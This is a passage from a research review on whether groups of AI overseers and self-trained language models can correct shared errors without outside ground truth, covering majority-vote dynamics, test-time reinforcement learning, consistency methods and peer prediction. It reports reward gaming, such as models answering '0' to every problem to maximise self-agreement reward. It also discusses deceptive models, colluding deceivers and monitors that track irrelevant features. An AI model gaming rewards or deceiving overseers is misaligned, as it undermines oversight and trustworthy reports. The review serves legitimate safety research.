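| 5% | 94.0% wrong | 56.0% wrong |
| 10% | 83.3% wrong | 66.7% wrong |
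| Above 11.1% | 0% wrong | none |

Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, derives the same two solutions for a group whose members update one at a time. Gupta adds that in a finite group, perfect checks that never stop will eventually correct everyone, however low their rate, because a lucky run of them will occur at some point.

A wrong majority can take a very long time to correct. Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues (2020), in *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models*, analyse voting in dense networks where an attacker converts members of the majority with a fixed probability. The same mathematics describes an auditor who converts members of a wrong majority to the right answer. When the probability is below a critical value, the time before the majority falls grows faster than any power of the number of members.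 Above that value, the majority falls within a number of rounds that does not depend on the network's size.

A wrong majority is harder to overturn when each overseer polls more peers. With five random peers instead of three, the same calculation gives a critical rate of 16.5%, and Cruciani and colleagues show that this rate approaches one half as the number of peers grows. If overseers copy one random peer, there is no critical rate, and any fixed rate of checking quickly overturns the majority.

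### Concentrating the checks

Because of the barrier, the timing of checks can matter as well as their number. Gupta considers pausing the votes for a burst of checks, then resuming them. If 87.5% of a large group is wrong, a burst equal to three quarters of a check per member lowers the wrong share only to about 41%, because some random checks land on members that are already right. This is below one half, so the voting then completes the recovery. If the same checks are spread over eight rounds of updates, they replace only 9.4% of the updates, which is less than one in nine, and the group settles at about 85% wrong.

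Small groups need a larger margin, because chance can push the share of wrong members back above half. Gupta considers a group of 16 members, 14 of them wrong. Nine random checks are enough on average to bring the wrong share below half, but a 95% chance of lasting recovery takes 23. If one check in five writes the wrong answer, the number needed on average rises from nine to 13.

A better design can avoid much of this checking. Checking each of the 16 members once would correct the whole group, and a single check would be enough if one authoritative answer could reach every member directly. It is unclear how closely language models follow the equations. Gupta collected 13,392 responses from two models in a similar voting process, and none of the four comparisons between checking schedules showed a clear difference.

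### The same robustness protects errors

An outside check that sets a cell to the right answer is mathematically the same as a fault that sets it to the wrong one, with the labels swapped. Under a symmetric rule, a wrong grid can therefore withstand checking at the same rate that a correct grid can withstand one-way faults. The thresholds for one-way faults (fully biased noise) can thus be read as the rate of checking needed to dislodge an error.

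| How each member updates | Checks needed to dislodge a wrong majority | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copies one random peer | any positive rate | proof, Cruciani and colleagues |
| Majority of three random peers | 11.1% of updates | calculation above |
| Majority of five random peers | 16.5% | same method |
| Symmetric five-cell vote on an infinite grid | any positive rate | Toom's theorem |
| Toom's rule on a grid | about 5.3% | simulation, Swart and colleagues |
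| Asymmetric five-cell vote on a grid | about 5% | simulation, Pajouheshgar and colleagues |
| One of the trained rules on a grid | about 9% or 11%, depending on which state is wrong | simulation, Pajouheshgar and colleagues |

The two rules that checking can correct at any positive rate are also the two that one-way faults can corrupt at any positive rate. No symmetric rule in the table is both hard to corrupt and easy to correct. The trained rule's thresholds differ slightly between the two directions, but this would help only someone who knew in advance which state was likely to be wrong.

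Toom's rule and the vote among three random peers both take a majority of three, but their thresholds differ by a factor of two. The calculation for random peers assumes that members are independent. On a grid, neighbouring cells influence one another, and correct cells can form clusters that support each other. Pajouheshgar and colleagues warn that such averaged calculations usually overestimate how well a majority vote preserves its state. For several of their trained rules, however, the calculation underestimates this and predicts no memory at all. The 1/9 figure is therefore an unreliable estimate for any arrangement in which overseers consult the same few neighbours.

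### If the overseers start mostly right

Developers would start with trained models that give correct verdicts on most cases, rather than with overseers that are all wrong. Stability is an advantage when most verdicts are already correct. In the worked example without checks or faults, a group that is 60% right becomes more than 99% right in six steps. This is a good reply to the symmetry argument, because the starting state favours the truth.

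Whether voting corrects an error depends on whether most overseers are right about that particular case. Suppose overseers review ten equally common types of bug. 95% of them are right on eight of the types and only 20% are right on the other two, for an average of 80%. Voting brings accuracy close to 100% on the eight types and close to zero on the other two. The average is still about 80%, but the overseers now agree on everything, so disagreement no longer helps identify the cases where they are wrong.

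Faults raise the starting majority the group needs. If 5% of the overseers switch to the wrong verdict at each step, the table of barriers applies with right and wrong exchanged, and more than 56% of the group must start out right. At 10%, more than two-thirds must. Cruciani and colleagues prove the general result that a smaller starting majority can withstand less interference.

For Toom's rule and similar automata, de Maere and Ponselet (2011), in *Exponential Decay of Correlations for Strongly Coupled Toom Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, give a condition that is sufficient for recovery from an imperfect start. It has the same form as the limit on coinciding faults, but applies to cells that are wrong at the start. For every set *Λ* of cells, the starting state must satisfy

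Prob(every cell in *Λ* is wrong) ≤ *K ε*′^|*Λ*|,

where |*Λ*| is the number of cells in the set, *K* is a constant and *ε*′ is a small enough number. If faults are also rare enough, and the chance of a fault depends only weakly on the neighbouring cells, the grid approaches the mostly right state exponentially fast.

A mistake that the whole group shares violates this condition for the same reason that a common cause of faults breaks the earlier limit, though scattered mistakes can satisfy it. On a grid of unlimited size, even a 1% chance that every overseer starts out wrong about the same case violates the condition, whatever the value of *K*.

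Anyone who relies on a good start therefore has to show that most overseers are right on each kind of case they will meet, and that their initial mistakes rarely coincide. Measuring either requires cases whose correct answers are known from a source other than the overseers' agreement.

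## What happens when models train on their own majority vote

Majority-vote training is the closest experiment so far to self-correction with no outside check. A language model answers each question many times and is then trained to give its most common answer more often, without being told whether that answer is right. Before training, every model's most common answer is right on some questions and wrong on others, so the experiment shows how the training affects both kinds of question.

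### The training loop

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version, called test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs which earned a reward become more likely. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The method repeats four steps for each question:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, with some randomness so that they differ.
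2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update based on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose 28 solutions end in 12, 20 end in 15, and the rest give scattered answers. Every solution ending in 12 receives the reward, even if the right answer is 15. In the next round the model gives 12 slightly more often.

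He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training kept one round's label fixed and ran until it could raise the reward no further, the new probability *p*′ would satisfy

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *e*^(1/*β*) · *p*/(1 − *p*),

where a larger *β* holds the model closer to its previous version. With *β* = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64%, 83% and 93% in three such rounds. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability, that probability tends to 1. The proof works equally well for a wrong answer.

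### What the models gain

Accuracy often rises substantially. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, but on a graduate-level science test it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. *CoRE* (2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 percentage points over 42 combinations of model and test.

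Training on majority votes can match training on the true answers for a while. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared the two methods on three sets of mathematics problems. On two sets, majority voting reached about the same peak accuracy on new questions. On the third and hardest, it reached 75% of the final accuracy from training on true answers, then declined.

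These gains depend on what the model can already do. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), 30 training steps raised a Qwen model's score from 54.2% to 70.5% on MATH-500, but only from 2.2% to 5.2% on a set of logic puzzles.

A model trained on its own majority vote can become more accurate than that vote was at the start. Zuo and colleagues found that the average accuracy of one model's solutions ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. This could not happen if training only moved each answer towards the first majority answer, but the same model answers every question, so training on one question changes its answers to others. When He and colleagues trained a model on single questions where the most highly rewarded solution was usually wrong, its answers to two questions outside the training set still went from wrong to right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines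 why wrong votes can still produce useful updates.

Zuo and colleagues' smaller model probably learned to finish its answers properly as well as to solve more problems, so part of the gain may also have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, it wrote about 2,300 tokens (word fragments) per solution before training and about 620 after, with a limit of 3,072.

Results on individual problems are less encouraging. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem through training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They newly learned 0.7%, and their accuracy fell on 21.6%. A small Llama model lost accuracy on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, yet its average score rose because it became more consistent on problems it already tended to get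 right. The strongest of the three models lost accuracy on only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems.

### Why more votes do not help

The label can be wrong for two reasons. A small sample may miss the answer that the model gives most often, or that answer may itself be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability *ρ*, the chance that a vote among *m* samples misses the model's more common answer is at most

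exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²).

More samples therefore remove the first error and make the second more certain. If a model is right 40% of the time, a vote among three samples gives the right label 35% of the time, but a vote among 65 gives it only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to identify a wrong underlying majority without outside supervision.

### The race between two answers

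*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines which answer a model eventually settles on for each question. The paper calls this lock-in, defined as one answer reaching a probability of 95%. On hard questions, that answer is often wrong.

The researchers trained three models, with one to seven billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. For each model they chose 500 questions with ten options, none of which the model overwhelmingly favoured at the start. In most runs a model trained on a single question until it settled on one answer. This simple set-up let them measure each option's probability exactly.

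When two answers start out almost equally likely, chance can decide which one wins. The runner-up may win some votes in the first few rounds, and the updates then make it more likely to win again. Once either answer has a clear lead, each round tends to widen it, so chance matters less in later rounds. In the main simulated example, the last lead change came long before the typical run locked in.

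The lock-in law gives the runner-up's chance of winning. If the two leading answers start with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, then for small updates

Prob(runner-up wins) ≈ Φᶜ(*β*/*σ̄*), where *β* = ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/√*η*.

Here *β* is the initial gap between the answers, not the *β* in He and colleagues' formula. The number *η* measures how far each update moves the gap. The constant *σ̄* measures the accumulated randomness of the votes, with early votes counting most. Φᶜ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The runner-up therefore wins half the time from a tie, 16% of the time when *β* equals *σ̄*, and 2.3% of the time when *β* is twice *σ̄*.

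In the simulated example, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. According to the formula, updates a quarter as large would double *β* and cut this to about 15%. Smaller updates therefore make the outcome less random, but they favour the answer that starts in the lead, whether or not it is right. For one of the models, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, and on those, training could reach the correct answer only if the runner-up won by chance.

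The simple law assumes that each answer has its own adjustable score. In a real network the same parameters influence all ten options, so lowering the scores of the weaker options can also lower the score of one of the leaders. Hwang and colleagues found that the simple law fitted the results only if they assumed updates 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones. They corrected the law by adding a term for this side effect, which they could calculate from the untrained model. The side effect is sometimes large enough to make the runner-up the favourite.

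They also simulated each race before training began, using measurements of the untrained model. These forecasts predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards, although their probabilities were sometimes too confident or too cautious. The forecasts do not use any information about which option is correct. The correct answer affects the outcome only through what the model had learned before the voting started.

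Lock-in appears to be permanent under continued training of the same kind. Hwang and colleagues kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked. This is unsurprising. If the winner appears in 95% of samples and a single rival in the other 5%, the rival would win an eight-sample vote only about once in 5,000 updates. All eight samples would agree about two-thirds of the time, and in those cases every solution earns the same reward, so the question produces no update.

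These runs used single-letter answers and no written reasoning. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models wrote out full solutions to mathematics problems. The right answer often won early votes and then disappeared, and questions that had deteriorated rarely recovered. Their remedy uses no outside information. It tracks how often the label changes, weakens updates while the label is unstable, gives a small reward to strong minority answers, and skips some updates on questions that seem to have locked. For the Llama model, this cut the share of deteriorating problems from 60.2% to 28.0%. Some of the damage therefore comes from the training method and can be avoided, but a model that consistently prefers a wrong answer still cannot discover the mistake.

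### Harder questions, and running code as a check

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. They also tested whether running code could correct the votes. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program, an interpreter runs it, and the second model compares the output with the solution's answer. In the best-performing setting, a solution that passes this check counts as five votes.

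Suppose 30 solutions give a wrong answer and none passes, while 20 give the right answer and five pass. If each passing solution counts as five votes, the right answer wins by 40 votes to 30, and training then rewards agreement with it.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Difficulty level | Before training | After voting alone | After voting with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
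| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% | 49.0% |

Wrong majorities only partly explain the fall from 95% to 47%, since harder problems would also limit a model trained on true answers. Zuo and colleagues also report a fall for the same starting model, from 71.2% on the easiest level to 39.2% on the hardest. Their figures may be lower because they trained on each level separately.

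Code checks added two points on the hardest level and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8%. They helped in all 15 combinations of model and test, but some gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The checker judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, and giving extra weight to solutions that passed worked better than discarding all those that failed. If the second model copies a solution's mistaken premise into the checking program, the check can confirm a wrong answer.

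The same idea worked far better on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. Voting alone lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. A solver with the right constraints can always solve a puzzle this small, so this is close to the best case for an outside check.

Liao and colleagues used models with one to four billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest current models, whose majority vote would start out correct on many more of these problems.

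### One answer for every question

Long training can also lead a model to give the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues found that after accuracy peaked, a model began to write nearly random text before that answer, while its reward rose sharply. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem always agrees with itself and so earns the full reward.

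The number of training questions affects whether training stays stable. In a study by He and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for 600 steps stayed stable with 128 questions or fewer, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. On a large set, even the researchers' most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race between parameters that affect only one question and parameters that affect every question, such as a general tendency to say "yes". With *N* questions, each question's own parameters receive only 1/*N* of the training, while the shared ones receive some from every question.

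Ding's simplest model has *N* yes-or-no questions and three samples per vote. If the model says "yes" to a question with probability *p*, voting pushes that question towards its current majority with an average force of

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

Let *z*ᵢ be the log-odds of "yes" on question *i*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On average, it changes at the rate

d*z*ᵢ/d*t* = (*η*/*N*) *F*(*z*ᵢ) + *ηλ*² *F̄*,

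where *η* is the step size, *λ* is the strength of the shared parameter and *F̄* is the average force over all the questions. The first term moves each question towards its own majority. The second moves all of them in the same direction.

Suppose half the questions lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", equally strongly. The forces cancel, so *F̄* is zero. If a few chance votes then tilt the whole model slightly towards "yes", the forces towards "yes" strengthen and those towards "no" weaken, so the tilt grows. It keeps growing while the model's probability for its leading answers is below about 79%. Above that level, greater confidence weakens the force and the tilt shrinks. A larger *N* keeps the questions undecided for longer, which gives the tilt more time to grow.

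The critical number of questions is roughly

*N*_c ≈ 2.6 / (*λ*² ln[*F*\*/*F*₀]),

where *F*₀ is the force at the start and *F*\* is its maximum, about 0.096. The value 2.6 comes from simulations. If *λ* is 0.1 and the model starts out giving its leading answers 62% of the time, the formula puts the limit at about 500 questions, and the simulations put it at 536. Doubling *λ* reduces it to roughly a quarter.

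Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. A version without the shared tendency never collapsed, but nearly every run collapsed when Ding added a strong shared tendency back. This is good evidence that shared parameters cause the failure in that network. The theory was less accurate in predicting exactly when collapse would happen, and some networks collapsed even though they started out confident. Ding did not test the theory on a large language model, although the theory matches the dependence on dataset size that He and colleagues observed.

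As a remedy, Ding proposes a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" equally common across each batch of questions. In the simple model, a large enough bonus prevents collapse without slowing learning on individual questions. In the Transformer, the bonus kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because another pattern unrelated to the task spread across the questions. The bonus also relies on outside knowledge that the two answers should be about equally common.

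In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy on language models. They still rewarded agreement, but trained each model only on its written reasoning, not its final answer, so that it couldn't increase its reward simply by repeating a popular answer. Training stayed stable, and all three models' average scores across nine tests came within 0.7 points of those from training on true answers. Because the reward still depends on agreement, training can also reinforce a widely shared mistake in the reasoning.

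Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before performance declines, using a small set of questions with known answers to find the peak. This works, but it relies on those known answers as an anchor.

### How far the comparison with an automaton goes

A question with two leading answers resembles a grid with two stable states, because whichever answer gains a secure majority stays in place. In the simple lock-in law, the odds do not depend on how the answers are labelled.

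The resemblance weakens because each update in majority-vote training changes the model's parameters, which are the rule that produces the votes. Faults in Toom's and Gács's automata never change the rule. A few unlucky votes at the start of training can therefore have a lasting effect, which a few faulty cells in a large grid almost never do. Each update can also change the model's answers to other questions, which is how training can improve on the starting majority or collapse to one answer.

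This affects when outside checks are useful. In the earlier example of overseers who poll three random peers, correcting more than one in nine overseers at each step eventually overturns any wrong majority, however long it has lasted. But Liao and colleagues' code checker can only give extra votes to solutions the model has written. When Lin and colleagues followed the Llama model's failures on MATH-500, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while labels were still changing often, and in 3.3% after they settled. At 3.3%, about two of 64 solutions are correct, and even at five votes each, they cannot outvote 62 that agree on a wrong answer, so this kind of check has to come before the labels settle.

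## Whether consistency can replace ground truth

A consistency test checks only how answers relate to one another. For example, it can check that a model never accepts both a claim and its negation, even if nobody knows whether the claim is true. Majority-vote training uses a very simple relation, equality between repeated answers to the same question. Relations between answers to different questions can rule out many more errors, and for some computer programs it is possible to identify exactly which errors these relations cannot rule out.

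### Programs that test themselves

Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed ways to test a program without a list of right answers. Suppose a program *P* should multiply by 3 in arithmetic modulo 101, where only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The correct function *f* satisfies

*f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)

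for all *x* and *y*. A function with this property is linear. The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, runs the program on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks whether the outputs fit the equation.

Suppose *P* is right everywhere except at 20, where it returns 7 instead of 60. A test with *x* = 20 and *y* = 5 exposes the error, because 7 + 15 is 22 but *P*(25) is 75. About 3% of random tests fail. More generally, *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) shows that if a program differs from every linear function on at least a small share *ε* of inputs, the test fails with a probability at least proportional to *ε*. A program that nearly always passes is therefore close to some linear function.

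The test does not show which linear function the program computes. A program that multiplies by 5 passes every time, and so does a program that always returns 0. All 101 linear functions modulo 101, one for each multiplier, satisfy the equation. One trusted value is enough to identify the right function, because *f*(1) is the multiplier. Anyone who knows that *f*(1) is 3 can reject the other 100 functions. Consistency reduces the number of trusted values needed from 101 to one, but not to zero. The equation also depends on outside knowledge, since somebody had to know that the right function is linear.

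A mostly correct program can then repair its own errors. To find *f*(20), the corrector avoids running *P* on 20. It picks a random number *r*, such as 33, and computes

*P*(20 + 33) − *P*(33) = 58 − 99 = −41,

which is 60 modulo 101, the right answer. Because *r* is random, each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any number. If *P* is wrong on 5% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 10% of the time, and the majority of 11 such attempts is wrong at most about three times in 10,000. The same trick gives a reliable reading of *f*(1), in case *P* happens to fail at 1.

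This works even for an input on which the program always fails, where a vote among repeated runs would return the same wrong answer. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* likens the method to an error-correcting code and notes that it extends to every function expressible as a low-degree polynomial. But the corrector restores whichever linear function is closest to the program's behavior. If *P* multiplies by 5 with occasional errors, the corrector multiplies by 5 on every input.

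### Labels that predict one another

A language model may have learned how verdicts on the safety of different pieces of code are related, even though no simple equation connects them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use this knowledge in a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which provides the strongest evidence so far that consistency can substitute for human labels.

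ICM starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has received no further training, and a set of unlabelled claims. It searches for the true-or-false labels that maximise

*U* = *α* Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled claims) − *I*.

*x*ᵢ is a claim and *y*ᵢ is its label. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others. *I* counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

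Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so there are four logically consistent ways to label them. One labelling favours honesty and correct code, and another favours lying and cheating. Every label in one is reversed in the other, and logical consistency alone cannot determine which is right. The first labelling is more predictable because the model has learned what people mean by "harmless".

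Trying every possible labelling would take too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks a claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps a change that raises *U*. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers *U*, but less often as the search goes on.

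Labelling takes about two to four steps per claim, and the researchers then train the model on those labels. The table compares the results with those from training on the labels supplied with each dataset. It also includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method that looks inside a model for a signal that takes opposite values on a claim and its negation.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM labels | CCS |
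|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% (true labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 92.0% (true labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (true labels) | 79.7% | not reported |

CCS cannot determine which of its two values means "true", so Wen and colleagues score both readings and report the better one. Scoring them requires known answers, much as a linear program needs the value of *f*(1).

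The researchers thought these results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels deleted. One of them also reproduced the findings independently with different code. On the blog posts, the five people they recruited were right only about 60% of the time, so the method elicited an ability that its human supervisors lacked.

Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to train a reward model, which scores replies, from 5,000 unlabelled pairs of replies. They used those scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the two assistants, so this comparison is less direct than the ones in the table.

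### Pretraining as a hidden anchor

Two further experiments by Wen and colleagues help show where the right answers come from. In one, they defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun, and asked ICM to label the pairs by quality. It did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned connects quality with the sun. In the other, they made all the initial labels wrong. Accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, whereas a noisy automaton that starts out wrong stays wrong. The labels can recover because the pretrained model evaluates them, and its parameters stay fixed during the search. However, starting with random labels on every claim often trapped the search in a poor solution.

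Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, develop this into a theory. They define the coherence of a set of answers *a*₁, *a*₂, … as

*χ* = Σₙ log₂ *P*(*a*ₙ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the whole set. ICM's mutual predictability is a close relative that conditions each answer on all the others, instead of only the earlier ones.

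The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most likely individual answers. In one example, a model predicts which sauces a person uses. It gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a 35% chance, so each is more likely than mayonnaise on that food. Mayonnaise on both is still the most coherent answer. Coherence therefore means fit with what the model has learned, and it can only be as good a guide to truth as that learning.

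The theory makes this dependence explicit. If *N* questions have known answers, and training balances accuracy on those against coherence, then with probability 1 − *δ* the accuracy over all questions is at least

1 − √[(2*G* + 2 log₂(1/*δ*))/*N*], where *G* = −2*χ*\* + log₂ *e*

and *χ*\* is the coherence of the true answers. Suppose *N* is 10,000 and *δ* is 1%. If the model gives the true answers a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, the guarantee is about 85%. If it gives them 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the guarantee drops to 55%.

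This theorem includes labelled examples, while ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that optimising coherence alone can have the same effect, because the pretrained model already encodes the data it learned from. They also prove that a model closer to the process that generated the data gives a better worst-case guarantee, but they have not compared their approach with other ways of preventing overfitting.

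In their experiment on school mathematics, a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds of revising its answers to fit one another. Accuracy peaked at 45.9% on average across runs, usually about halfway through, and later rounds lost part of the gain.

One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that the theory must also fit everything else the model has learned, and that most falsehoods conflict with some of it. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their analysis implies that the guarantee no longer holds when new questions have nothing in common with the earlier training data.

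Pretraining text is therefore an unusual anchor, because the result depends on how well the text reflects the truth, yet nobody has checked most of it. It can still be a better anchor than the people who would otherwise supply labels. A model that merely repeated popular beliefs would do badly on the misconceptions task, which consists of questions that people often get wrong. The blog experiment also shows that a model can combine many weak clues in human writing more accurately than a human reader can.

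But the researchers could measure these successes only because somebody already had the answers. The pretrained model may not give useful answers to questions that no human writing bears on. Pretraining also doesn't establish what people want from a system. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended.

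### When another feature stands out more than truth

Methods like ICM find a concept that makes the labels predictable, but it may be the wrong one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In place of ICM, they used a related method that takes less compute and labels examples repeatedly, guided by its own previous labels. They report that *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, had found this method's labels similarly accurate. Canavan and colleagues also tested CCS and several other probes, which take their answers from the model's internal activity.

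In the first test, the model was given two solutions to a mathematics problem and told that a professor favoured the answer in one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Odd punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two. The professor's opinion probably lowered accuracy more because the model represents it more prominently.

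Even when the researchers clearly asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes.

Unbalanced data caused a different failure. An overseer looking for sabotage will see mostly harmless work, so the researchers trained methods on unlabelled sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. No method that relied on the unlabelled commands exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, training on a few trivial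 facts with known answers therefore detected malicious commands better than relying on consistency among the commands.

The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are not objectively right or wrong. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions middling scores. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50% means equal confidence on both, and a result near 100% is ideal. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well.

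They tried two remedies: combining many probes, in the hope that some track the truth, and mixing consistency with training on easy labelled examples. Each helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The tests used fairly small models and some artificial datasets, and did not include methods that retrain the whole model, so stronger versions may do better. Noticing a failure in real use is a harder problem, because a team that uses these methods for lack of right answers also has none to check whether the method is tracking politics or flattery instead of truth.

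### Paying for informative agreement

Economists have studied a similar problem among people, who may be lazy or dishonest. Peer prediction pays each person according to how well their report helps to predict other people's reports, so it needs no right answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, the predictor, estimates the probability of participant B's answer before and after reading participant A's answer, and A's score is

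ln *P*(B's answer | A's answer) − ln *P*(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the probability from 50% to 80%, A earns 0.47. If a misleading answer lowers it to 20%, A loses 0.92.

Honesty is an equilibrium of this game, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. The basic proof assumes that all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu, Carroll and Allen also prove an approximate version for when beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and predictors drawn from the same population. Both results cover only a participant who changes strategy alone, so they don't protect against a group that lies together.

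Uninformative agreement can be an equilibrium too. If every other reviewer approves everything, a reviewer gains nothing by reading carefully. Designers can deal with this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so that constant approval earns nothing. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that when each report has two possible values, a suitable payment rule can give honest reviewers a higher payment than they would get in any other equilibrium.

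Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that such results assume each person observes only one thing about each item. Students who grade essays, for example, can also see an essay's length without reading it. Suppose two reviewers each flag half of all code changes. If they read carefully, they agree 80% of the time, and each scores 0.3 after the 50% agreement expected by chance is subtracted. If they instead flag every change to a file whose name has an odd number of letters, they always agree and each scores 0.5.

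Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on reports can exclude this in every setting, unless its designer knows in advance how the useful observations are distributed. Their argument resembles the symmetry argument about voting. If a rule can elicit either of two kinds of observation, the better-paid kind may be the irrelevant one. The reports would be the same whichever kind was irrelevant, so a rule based only on them cannot distinguish the two cases. For language models, the professor's opinion in Canavan and colleagues' test could have the same role as the file name.

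The results on language models are promising but uneven. Qiu, Carroll and Allen trained an eight-billion-parameter model to deceive, then restored most of its lost accuracy by retraining it on peer-prediction scores from a predictor with only 135 million parameters. In a separate test, models asked to judge answers directly did worse than guessing against deceivers five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against deceivers 100 times larger. Peer-prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

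The scores are also less reliable when more participants are deceptive. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter predictor, they favoured honesty when one participant was deceptive but deception when two or three were. A smaller predictor did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### What a few trusted checks change

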